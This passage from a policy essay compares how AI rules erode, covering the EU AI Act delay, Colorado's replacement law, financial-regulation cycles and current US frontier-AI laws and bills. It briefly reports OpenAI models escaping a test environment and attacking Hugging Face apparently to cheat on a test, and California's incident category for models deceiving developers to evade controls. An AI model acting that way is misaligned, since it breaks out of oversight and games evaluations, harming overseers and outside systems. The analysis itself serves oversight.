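These figures come from opponents of the delay, and the spending covered far more than the AI Act. Companies also have to carry out the rules, so officials would need to meet them often even without lobbying. Industry had more access than its critics by these figures, but that doesn't prove access changed the outcome. The change in the Commission's position is better evidence of influence, though the worsening delay in the standards could partly explain it.

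The Commission also published no impact assessment. It described the amendments as technical and said there were no meaningful options to compare. Niestadt points out that the EU's own guidelines call for an assessment whenever the Commission can choose between policies. It had that choice here, because the Act already allowed it to write its own specifications if the standards were late, and it could have proposed a shorter delay or a narrower exemption. By the Commission's estimate, the amendments would save companies up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that would come from dropping the duty to train staff, which did not depend on the missing standards.

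Critics objected that people would lose protections during the delay. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews that a biased AI model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. The European consumer organisation BEUC said that the changes went far beyond targeted amendments. By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels made cosmetic changes and gave itself more time. If she is right, companies will make the same complaints in 2027 and legislators may postpone the duties again.

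The postponement looks mostly like a practical fix to give the standards bodies more time. The weaker training duty and the larger exemption weren't needed for that, so they look more like a retreat from the original rules. A second delay after the standards were ready would be much harder to defend.

### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's law, SB 24-205, dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required developers of these systems and businesses using them to take reasonable care to prevent unfair treatment of groups such as women or ethnic minorities. The businesses also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's effects every year. The case for these duties was that a faulty system can turn down thousands of people before anyone notices a pattern, and that the people it rejects rarely have the evidence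 to prove discrimination.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law in May 2024 but told legislators he worried that it would burden a growing industry and add to a patchwork of state laws. He also objected that it covered discriminatory results even if nobody had intended them, and he urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. Companies preparing for the law therefore had notice from the start that it might change.

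Colorado legislators failed to agree on a new version in 2025, so they moved the law's start date to June 30, 2026. In the following months, Trump singled out Colorado for criticism in his December order on state AI laws, and xAI sued the state with the Justice Department's support. Colorado's attorney general, Phillip Weiser, said he would not enforce the old law that summer while the state prepared its replacement, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court had temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27.

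The replacement, SB 26-189, went from introduction to signature in 13 days. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that legislators introduced it on May 1, the Senate passed it on May 7, the House passed it on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14. The House vote was 57 to 6, according to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the 2024 law will never take effect.

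The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination by AI systems, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also drops the risk management programmes and yearly assessments, which Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* calls two of the old law's most burdensome requirements. Ordinary laws against discrimination still apply, so a lender can't lawfully reject people because of their race, but businesses no longer have a special duty to look for discrimination in advance.

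The remaining duties mostly concern individual decisions. They apply when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about someone, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Particle News' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* reports that a business must tell people it uses such a tool, keep records for three years, explain decisions in plain language, let people correct wrong information and offer a meaningful review by a human. The law is stricter in one respect. A company can't use a contract to make somebody else pay for its discriminatory use of the technology, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

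These duties cost businesses less and give a rejected applicant something to act on. They are less useful for discovering that a system treats a whole group badly, because each applicant sees only one decision. Colorado has yet to enforce either version of the law. The new one is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

### Why Colorado lost more of its law

Federal pressure probably affected the timing of Colorado's changes more than their direction. Polis had asked for changes eight months before Trump returned to office, and legislators had been trying to revise the law since Polis signed it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a main sponsor of the 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement. Democrats held both chambers and the governorship throughout,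 so this repeal did not follow a change of party control, unlike most of the repeals in Congress that Ragusa and Birkhead studied.

Changing the law required more people to agree in the EU than in Colorado. The Commission had to propose the changes, and a majority in Parliament and a large majority of national governments had to accept them. Members of Parliament who distrusted the plan could trade their votes for the registration duty and the new ban. Colorado's consumer advocates faced a governor who had doubted the law from the start and a large majority in both parties that wanted to replace it.

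Missing documents were a much bigger problem in Europe than in Colorado, whose law did not depend on new technical standards and gave some legal protection to businesses that followed an existing federal guide to managing AI risks. Yet Colorado gave up more of its law than the EU did. Late standards gave European legislators a good reason for delay, but legislators can abandon a law without that reason if critics persuade them that it would cost too much. Colorado's replacement law may depend more on later documents than the original did, since Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that the attorney general will now write regulations for it.

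Both laws would have taken effect if legislators had done nothing. That default did little to protect the laws, because majorities wanted to change them and the approaching start dates gave those majorities a reason to act.

### The risk of a long wait

Colorado originally allowed about 20 months between signing its law and applying it, then extended that to 25. The EU extended its delay from 24 months to 40 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 36 months to 48 for systems in products. In that time, the legislators who wrote a law may leave office or change their minds, and companies can lobby against it without having to show that it has harmed them.

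The parts of the AI Act that started early generally survived better. The original bans and the rules for general-purpose models applied within a year, and the 2026 regulation kept their main requirements. An early start may help a rule survive, but legislators had probably given the longest waits to the duties that were hardest to carry out, and those duties would have drawn complaints on any timetable. An early start also didn't protect the duty to train staff, which legislators weakened even though it had applied since February 2025.

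A legislature could still shorten the wait for duties that need no technical standard, such as registering a system, keeping records or reporting accidents. For duties that do need one, it could require the regulator to publish temporary specifications if the standards are late. Companies would then have rules to follow on the starting date, and late standards would no longer delay the law.

Neither law is a clear example of a rule written after a shock. The European Commission proposed the high-risk duties in 2021, well before ChatGPT, and Colorado was responding to worries about discrimination that had been growing for years. EU legislators added most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and the timetable for those rules did not change. Two laws are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a statute can lose much of its force without anyone breaking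 it, a regulator enforcing it or a court testing it.

The EU and Colorado changed their laws before the main duties applied, so there is very little evidence about whether those duties would have worked. Researchers could check how employers responded to New York City's law on hiring software because it took effect. They can't do the same for Colorado's yearly assessments, or for the EU's high-risk duties before December 2027. Companies that prepared early for Colorado's law also spent money on duties the state then dropped, while those that waited spent nothing. If companies conclude that waiting saves money, fewer will be ready when the next law is due to start, and more will ask for a delay.

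## Whether AI follows the financial pattern and whether its rules should last

Most of the evidence for the four views of durability comes from finance, and AI may not follow the same pattern. Advice on making a rule last is also useful only if the rule deserves to last, and scholars have disagreed for decades about the merits of crisis rules. Dagher found that governments loosened rules before nearly every crash he studied, but he declines to say how strict the rules should have been.

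### Three models of the regulatory cycle

McDonnell groups the scholars who accept that the cycle exists under three models, which differ mainly on who lobbies in quiet years and how hard it is to write a good rule.

In the overreaction model, lightly regulated markets are unstable, but rules to steady them are hard to write. Governments regulate too little during a boom, when industry groups prevail, and too much after a crash, when angry voters who know little about finance do. These errors roughly cancel out, so the average level of regulation over several decades is about right. Someone who accepts this model would try to reduce the swings without preventing change, using independent agencies, official critics, automatic triggers, and studies or reviews that leave the law in force.

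Supporters of the overregulation model, including Romano, mostly blame laws passed after a crisis. They think lobbying in quiet years is fairly balanced because some groups benefit from regulation. Established firms may welcome rules that keep competitors out, trial lawyers like rules that let investors sue, and officials gain influence as their rulebook grows. Supporters also think markets usually work well and are extremely difficult to regulate, so a hasty law will probably do harm and then be hard to remove. They favour obstacles to new rules, close scrutiny by the courts, and sunset clauses.

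In the deregulation model, which Coffee's work supports, most of the blame lies with what happens in booms. Groups that usually defend the rules lose interest when everyone is making money, and the largest banks support loosening them because they expect to be rescued. A crisis then gives capable reformers a rare chance to pass rules the public needed all along. On this view, markets are deeply unstable, and regulating them is difficult but manageable. The remedy would be to pass strong rules while people are paying attention and make them hard to undo, so expiry dates would be a mistake.

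### What financial history can and cannot show

McDonnell prefers the overreaction model because American crises have produced both good and bad rules. The Panic of 1907 led Congress to create the Federal Reserve. It has made serious mistakes, but few people would abolish it. Deposit insurance, which Congress introduced after the crash of 1929, ended runs on ordinary banks. The same reforms capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits, which most economists find hard to justify. McDonnell has similar doubts about the Glass-Steagall Act and about the audits of internal controls that Congress required after Enron.

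The extreme versions of the other two models fit this history badly. American governments loosened financial rules for more than three decades from the early 1970s, though some supporters of the overregulation model see almost no loosening even in booms. Even in 2007 the rules were much stronger than before the New Deal, contrary to pessimists on the other side, who expect each boom to leave regulation weaker than before. McDonnell also thinks harmful rules may tend to disappear, because they cost more and so attract more opposition. For example, the interest caps have gone, while deposit insurance and capital requirements remain.

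He concedes that this evidence is too weak to settle the matter and that scholars tend to find what they expect. Someone who thought the interest caps were a good rule would draw the opposite lesson from their removal. He also admits that the JOBS Act is a striking exception to the cycle. Congress passed it in 2012, less than two years after the Dodd-Frank Act, and it loosened securities rules long before memories of the crisis had faded.

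Large errors can also cancel out in an average. Suppose we score each rule by how much stricter it is than it should be, with negative numbers for rules that are too weak. If paperwork for hiring software scores +3 and testing of frontier models scores −3, the total error is zero, but the sum of the squared errors is 9 + 9 = 18. McDonnell proposes both measures and suspects that the record is mixed. The sum of squared errors is more useful for AI, because excessive paperwork on hiring doesn't make up for a missing test for biological weapons.

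*Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) later tested parts of the overregulation model on 25 important banking laws that Congress passed between 1927 and 2010. Romano's estimate implies that the odds of such a law passing in a given year were nearly four times higher during a crisis, or in the two years after it, than at other times. Laws from those periods contained more requirements, were more complex, and led to more regulation, although one of the three crises had a much smaller effect than the others. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* adds that Congress often passed crisis laws without a hearing and under procedures that restricted amendments.

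These findings make it more likely that the laws were drafted carelessly, but, as Romano herself says, they do not show that the laws did harm. A crisis can damage an economy for years, so a costly rule may still be worth having if it makes the next crisis less likely or less severe.

The evidence for the deregulation model has a similar gap. *Regulation, Financial Crises and Liberalization Traps* cites research finding that governments had liberalised their financial systems before about 70 per cent of the banking crises studied. Like Dagher's cases, this sample leaves out governments that liberalised and had no crisis.

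### Early AI rules and early repeal

The overregulation model has a strong argument in AI, because a law written early may lock in a poor understanding. Someone drafting a law in 2023 would naturally have measured a model by the computing used in pretraining, but developers have since moved much of their effort to later stages. A law drafted in the summer of 2026 would probably concentrate on models breaking into computer systems, because that had just happened, and might barely cover dangers that had not yet made the news.

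Companies that have paid to comply with such a law may not want it repaired. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, who said in 2015 that burdensome regulation "acts as a bit of a moat around our business". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a similar view from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He thought the rules OpenAI requested in August 2026 could burden smaller developers, but also that they might be necessary.

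Supporters of the deregulation model can reply that removing a rule early leaves too little time to judge whether it works. Developers reported to the government under Biden's order for about a year, and Colorado's first law never applied. Even a few years may be too short when the danger is rare. If a rule halved the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of five years without a disaster would rise only from about 90 per cent (0.98^5) to about 95 per cent (0.99^5). A reviewer could therefore learn almost nothing about whether the rule worked from five years without a disaster.

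The overreaction model is less reassuring for AI than for finance because it relies on governments learning by trial and error. The United States has had more than a century to do this with banks. It suffered a depression, wrote new rules, removed some of the bad ones and tried again after the next crisis. AI safety rules have existed for about three years. If one mistake could do permanent damage, it's little comfort that strict and lax periods might eventually balance out.

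One of McDonnell's objections to crisis rules, that they put new burdens on banks when credit is scarce, mostly does not apply to AI, because an AI accident creates no comparable shortage. The model that caused the accident still exists, and other developers may soon build models that can do the same. It is therefore reasonable to tighten the rules straight after an AI shock, even if haste makes the details worse.

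Even someone unsure which model is right has a reason to keep duties that produce evidence, such as reporting incidents and letting outsiders test AI systems, because the evidence would help show which other rules to drop. But these duties can be expensive. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI said stronger security for its own training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A legislature could start with incident reports, which cost much less, and require continuous monitoring only for the most capable systems.

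### Faster change and more frequent shocks

McDonnell expects the regulatory cycle to be stronger in finance than in other fields, because the same forgetfulness drives both the market and its regulators. AI models become more capable whether or not anyone feels optimistic, so the danger can keep growing while public concern rises and falls.

Credit cycles last years, while Mehta measures cycles of AI progress in weeks or quarters. This makes rules more likely to erode, because a detailed rule soon becomes outdated and gives its opponents an honest reason to attack it. Romano would review a crisis law after five or six years. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, it will fall by a factor of about 180 in five years, but by a factor of just under three in one year, a change that a regulator can correct for.

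AI changes quickly, which is a reason to give different parts of a law different lifetimes. The duty to test a frontier model and report the results could be permanent, since it will make sense for as long as such models are dangerous. The threshold for which models must comply could be reviewed every year, and the list of required tests every few months. Mehta similarly suggests reviewing what safety reports must contain at least once a year, with an emergency procedure for new kinds of risk. Officials could use a quick procedure to weaken the rules, but a law could discourage this by making them publish, with each change, which tests they had dropped and which models no longer had to comply.

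Shocks also come more often in AI. The economic historians Romano relies on identify three modern American banking crises, which began in 1929, 1984 and 2007. In April 2026 the public learned of an AI model that its developer considered too dangerous to release, and in July it learned that models had broken into outside systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on a test. Less than a month later, OpenAI said that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and paused some internal work on it.

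A series of shocks makes erosion less likely by refreshing people's memories, and it gives reformers more than one chance. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government rather than by companies. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cited the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents". A legislature could use one shock to pass reporting duties and the next to fill gaps that the reports had revealed. But people may get used to incidents that do them no harm, and a law expanded after each shock could become as complicated as the bank rules that Haldane criticised.

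### Shocks without a disaster

Millions of people had lost homes or jobs by the time Congress passed Dodd-Frank, whereas the public has become alarmed about AI mainly from seeing what it can do. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (November 2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

Rules that follow a display of AI capability are probably easier to erode than rules that follow a disaster, because opponents can say that nothing terrible happened and there may be few victims to contradict them. AI diplomacy is one example. The British government held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 startled politicians, and several countries founded safety institutes. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on global AI governance, describes the "whiplash"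 that followed. Within two years the British and American institutes had new names, and the 2025 summit had replaced "safety" in its title with "action". Many attendees thought it was more like a trade show than a forum for managing AI.

However, legislators who act before anyone has died can take more time. They can hold hearings, listen to critics and leave out duties that nobody can yet carry out, which would answer some of Romano's complaints. They would also need to record why they acted. If a law requires developers to publish the test results that caused the alarm, and to repeat the tests on later models, its defenders will have current evidence to cite after news coverage fades.

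### No accounts to audit and no rescue afterwards

A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its owners' capital, so an auditor can check the figures against each other. Mehta points out that AI capability has no such equation. There is also no market in which lenders and trading partners constantly reprice a developer's risk, as they do a bank's. He considers the objection that ratios and tiers borrowed from banking could therefore give false assurance.

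AI safety rules are more likely to erode if safety is poorly measured, because fewer people will notice. Barr could put a dollar figure on the loosening of the leverage ratio in 2025, but nobody could put a figure on the safety lost if a regulator dropped a test for deception.

Lawmakers can partly avoid the problem by regulating actions that outsiders can verify, such as whether an independent team had full access to a model before its release. Mehta also proposes counting the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, weighted by each expert's independence and access. In his illustration, an hour with full access to the model's internal workings counts as 1, and an hour with only the public interface counts as 0.2. If the experts were equally independent, 300 hours with full access would therefore count for more than 1,000 hours through the public interface, which would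 count as 200. The weights are guesses, and more testing doesn't make a model safe, but the measure would show when a developer had reduced outsiders' access while reporting the same number of hours.

Mehta borrows another protection from the Basel rules. Under the latest version, banks can still use their own risk models, but the resulting risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method gives. He would have regulators publish standard tables for scoring AI models, and have developers disclose both the standard score and their own. If the gap between the two grew, outsiders would have a warning that someone was manipulating the measurements.

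A central bank can lend freely to stop a panic after capital requirements have failed. No institution could similarly contain a dangerous model that had spread beyond its developer's control. The nearest equivalent is ordering a company to switch a model off, which works only while the developer still controls every copy. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

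AI safety rules may be slightly less likely to erode than financial rules. Some large banks support deregulation because they expect a bailout, but no AI company can expect the government to reverse a catastrophe. This restraint is weak, because a company would bear only a small part of the harm. The lack of a rescue does more to increase the harm from erosion than to prevent it, since a government that relaxed a rule too far might have no chance to correct its mistake.

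This favours rules that apply before a model is widely used, even inside the company that built it. Large banks must write "living wills", plans for closing them safely if they fail, and Mehta wants developers to prepare similar plans for shutting down a dangerous model. He notes that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy included commitments to pause in some circumstances, and that its 2026 version replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports. A company can rewrite a voluntary commitment at any time, so a shutdown plan would be more secure if the law required it.

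### Rivalry with China and between developers

Banks also complain that strict rules help foreign competitors, and governments created the Basel Accords partly to address this complaint. But few politicians think that losing a banking market would decide which country dominates the century, while many talk about losing the lead in AI that way. OpenAI (2025) told the US government that China had added 429 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51, and that the shortage threatened America's lead in AI. OpenAI was writing about electricity supply, but opponents of safety rules use the same reasoning. Revell (2026) reports in *Top AI companies call for safety measures* that when leading developers called for safeguards in September 2026, critics named competition with China among their objections.

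Competition makes AI rules more likely to erode, in the United States and elsewhere. An April 2026 article on Mondaq attributes part of the EU's retreat to competition with less regulated American and Chinese companies. It adds that Britain had shelved its AI bill and was promoting a lighter approach to attract business.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to explain why even a frightening accident might not slow a race. In a simplified version, leading is worth 10 to a developer, following is worth 2, and the expected loss from a disaster is 5 for everyone, whoever causes it. Leading then yields 10 − 5 = 5 and following yields 2 − 5 = −3, a difference of 8. If an accident convinces everyone that the expected loss is 50, the values become −40 and −48. The difference is still 8, so the developer has as much reason to race as before. If it also believes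 that its rival is more likely to cause the disaster, the accident gives it a stronger reason to lead.

The result depends on its assumptions, especially that the winner takes nearly everything and that a disaster hurts everyone equally. OpenAI's pause on some Astra work shows that developers do sometimes slow down. The paper's advice to change what developers gain and lose is still sensible. If the developer that caused a disaster had to pay for it, leading carelessly would become less attractive than following.

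A rule will also be easier to defend if it helps the country compete in AI. Requirements to protect models from theft make it harder for China to copy American work, so even politicians who dislike regulation may want to keep them. Mehta adds that agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would reduce the incentive to move development elsewhere. This would address complaints about European competition, but not about Chinese competition unless China joined.

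### Developers who ask for rules

In September 2026, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, committed the company to seeking mandatory national safety rules (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). The request included independent assessment and required evaluations before a model's release (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). Less than a week later, OpenAI backed parts of a bipartisan House bill, its first support for a federal requirement for outside audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). By October, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill.

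If the largest developers kept supporting safety rules, the rules would be much less likely to erode, since these companies would have the most money to spend on repeal. But their support may not set AI apart from finance as much as it seems to. McDonnell observes that even bankers may accept new rules after a crash, because they have just seen how much a crisis can cost them. They return to their old position as the boom resumes. OpenAI lobbied against California's frontier AI law in 2025, then asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026. Lehane says a recent jump in AI capabilities led the company to endorse some bills it had not previously supported. OpenAI changed its position quickly and could change it again, and Lehane describes the policy window as open only "for now".

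Reformers should get the main duties into law while the companies support them, and avoid designs that need the companies' continuing consent. They should also check what a company wants in return. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including California's. If Congress accepted that exchange and later weakened the federal law, the states could not easily resume regulating.

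Developers' support also raises the question of who benefits from the rules. OpenAI says they should cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, not start-ups. That limit would weaken Kimura's objection, but a fast-growing competitor would still face the full cost once it reached the frontier. Phasing in the duties as a company grew would reduce that barrier without exempting a dangerous model.

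### Observations that would settle the disagreements

A public record of mandatory test results would be the best evidence on whether early AI rules should last. If outside testers regularly discovered serious faults that developers had missed, and developers fixed them before release, the rules would be valuable even in years without an accident. If several years of tests found almost nothing new while small developers gave up or sold themselves to larger ones, Romano's case for pruning would be much stronger. Developers' behavior after a repeal would also be useful evidence, because if they kept testing just as thoroughly, that would show the rule had added little.

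To find out whether AI follows the financial pattern, researchers would need to compare years with many AI incidents to years with few. If regulators lost staff and legislators granted delays whenever incidents stopped, AI would be following the pattern. If rules changed mainly when a different party took office, regardless of what had happened in AI, elections would explain the changes better than fading memory. Developers' support for safety rules will be tested the first time a rule they endorsed delays a profitable release.

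A government tightening its AI rules without a new shock would be the most informative evidence on whether AI follows the financial pattern. Financial history suggests that this is possible. Fifteen of the 25 banking laws in Romano's study came outside crisis periods, although some may have loosened rules. *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge, 2022) ranked laws by how often later sources cited them and found that crises explain the timing of major securities laws well but that of banking laws much less. Romano rejects that paper's list of banking laws as unsuitable for her question, so the apparent link between crises and banking laws depends partly on which laws count as important.

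California's first review of its thresholds is nearly due, but any tightening soon afterwards will follow the break-ins of 2026 too closely to show whether AI follows the financial pattern. A review after a quiet year or two would be a fairer test, though AI may never have such a period.

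## How current AI laws and bills measure up

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and by the first week of December 2026 members of Congress had three serious bills. Nobody has yet tried hard to repeal any of the state laws, and Congress has not voted on the bills, so any judgement of how long these laws and bills would last has to rest on their design.

### Three state laws

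*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, finds that all three state laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a document explaining how a developer will assess and control the most serious risks from its models.

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest of these companies. For the largest, the penalty is trivial and bad publicity is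 the greater concern.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's law and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to *United States*, Tam's guide to the new requirements. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit of compliance from 2028.

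New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it charge large developers for its costs, as the department already does with banks and insurers. But New York's constitution requires the legislature to appropriate money before the state can spend it, so legislators can still limit the office's budget, as Congress does with the SEC's. The governor can replace the superintendent who runs the department. *Trump v. Slaughter* doesn't prevent New York from requiring cause to remove the superintendent, since the case concerned federal officials, but the state has not done so. The elected attorney general can sue for penalties even if a governor neglects the office.

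### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would set no binding federal safety standards. Both the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations,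 outside bodies that check developers' work.

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the original FRONTIER Act and introduced it in July. Her office published a summary of a revised version on November 19, but the new text was still unpublished a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Some details of the bill below therefore come from the July version and may have changed. A law or bill marked "not identified" in the table may still contain the provision.

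| Law or bill | Who enforces it | Source of money | Who gains from keeping it | Central limit | Review or expiry | Wait before duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Attorney general | State budget | Whistleblowers and researchers who use the reports | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Yearly recommendations, no expiry | About 3 months |
| New York: RAISE Act | Attorney general and a new state office | Charges on large developers, subject to appropriation | The new office and researchers | Same as California's | Yearly report, no expiry | About a year |
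| Illinois: SB 315 | State officials, with outside audits | Not identified | Auditors | One independent audit a year | Not identified | Audits begin in 2028 |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Department | Not identified | People harmed by AI, who could hold developers liable | Government safety standards | Not identified | 18 months for most duties, almost none for emergency powers |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Not identified | Verification organisations | No release without approval | Not identified | Not identified |
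| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Commerce Department | Not identified | Verification organisations | 10^26 operations (July version) | Yearly report on auditors' independence (July version) | 180 days to write rules (July version) |

No single law or bill combines all the strengths found across them. New York has the best-protected funding, though its legislature could still cut the amount. Illinois has done the most of any state to create a group that earns money from the law and so has a reason to defend it, but its auditors won't have that income until 2028. The MONITOR Act has the clearest limit, which is also the most likely to give developers a reason to want a well-staffed regulator, as required approval did for drug companies. California has the clearest schedule for review.

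The federal bills are weakest on funding. The Great American AI Act, the June predecessor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and a power to charge fees, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the draft would also have moved CAISI out of the federal measurement laboratory and made it close to a regulator. But the $100 million was only an authorisation, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The FRONTIER Act, the July bill, may have given the regulator even fewer resources, judging by a critique titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

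### California's law after a year

SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. Anthropic published a framework for the law in December 2025, and several competitors published or revised theirs around the time the law took effect. A developer may change its framework, even to lower its standards, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

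An early dispute showed that these promises may be hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyberattack abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

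OpenAI's reading may have been right, but if ambiguity protects a company, its lawyers have a reason to make the next framework vaguer. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that one of the main choices California still faces is how detailed frameworks should be. More detail would make a broken promise easier to prove, but it might also lead developers to promise less unless the state set a minimum.

SB 53's definition of an incident is another weak point. The law, as passed in 2025, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first three require actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

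No one was reported injured in the summer's break-ins into outside computer systems, so developers would probably have to report such a break-in only if it met the fourth definition. The state's first yearly summary could therefore leave out the incidents that most alarmed the public. The July FRONTIER Act also had four definitions, but three of them required no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It also gave developers 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in the June draft.

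California's emergency services office now has to decide which reports need urgent attention, with little precedent to guide it. It has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who worked on Singer and Ziosi's report while at Oxford. Others who worked on the report have joined companies that the law covers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, went to OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is and how easily a state office could lose its staff to developers that pay more, though they aren't evidence that anyone's judgement was compromised.

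The state has also not settled which companies the law should cover. A revenue threshold exempts small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of what a laboratory can build. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, was worth $32 billion in 2025 before it had sold a product. It would have been exempt from the duties that apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, however much computing it used.

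Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California will also have to respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. The quarterly summaries of internal risks are the state's most relevant tool, since the first such system would probably run inside a developer long before any customer used it. But developers write these summaries themselves, and California has no general requirement that they let outsiders test their models. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the state needs to strengthen the organisations that could do such testing.

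SB 53 looks likely to last, partly because it requires so little. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry, dropping provisions on safety and liability. In its first year, the law has produced documents that outsiders can usefully compare with what developers do, but there is no good evidence yet that it has prevented an accident.

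### The SAFE AI Act's long wait

The SAFE AI Act would do much more. Developers would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grew and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

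A president could replace the officials who would hold these powers. A secretary who opposed the law could approve every model, withdraw the evaluators or leave the limits on growth unused, all without asking Congress. Congress could make this harder in the final text by turning some of these powers, such as testing, into duties with deadlines that a court could enforce.

Evaluators also cost money every year. If CAISI placed 20 people in each of six companies at $400,000 a person, including equipment and overheads, it would spend $48 million a year, almost five times the maximum Congress allowed the institute in 2024. If Congress passed the duties without funding them, the law would require tests that nobody was available to run.

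The bill's liability rules may last better than its regulator. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems, the company could sue the developer whether or not the commerce secretary cared about the case. Victims and their lawyers would have a direct interest in keeping the rule, though it would do less to prevent a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the developer.

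Most of the bill's duties would begin 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, the month his successor takes office. The new administration would inherit rules no company had yet had to follow, and could announce that it would not enforce them, as Trump's officials did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Developers could also ask both candidates for a delay during the 2028 presidential campaign.

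If the computing needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that needed 10^26 operations when the president signed the law would need only about 2 × 10^25 (10^26 ÷ 2^(18/8)) when the duties began 18 months later. A fixed compute threshold would by then miss some models that the law was meant to cover.

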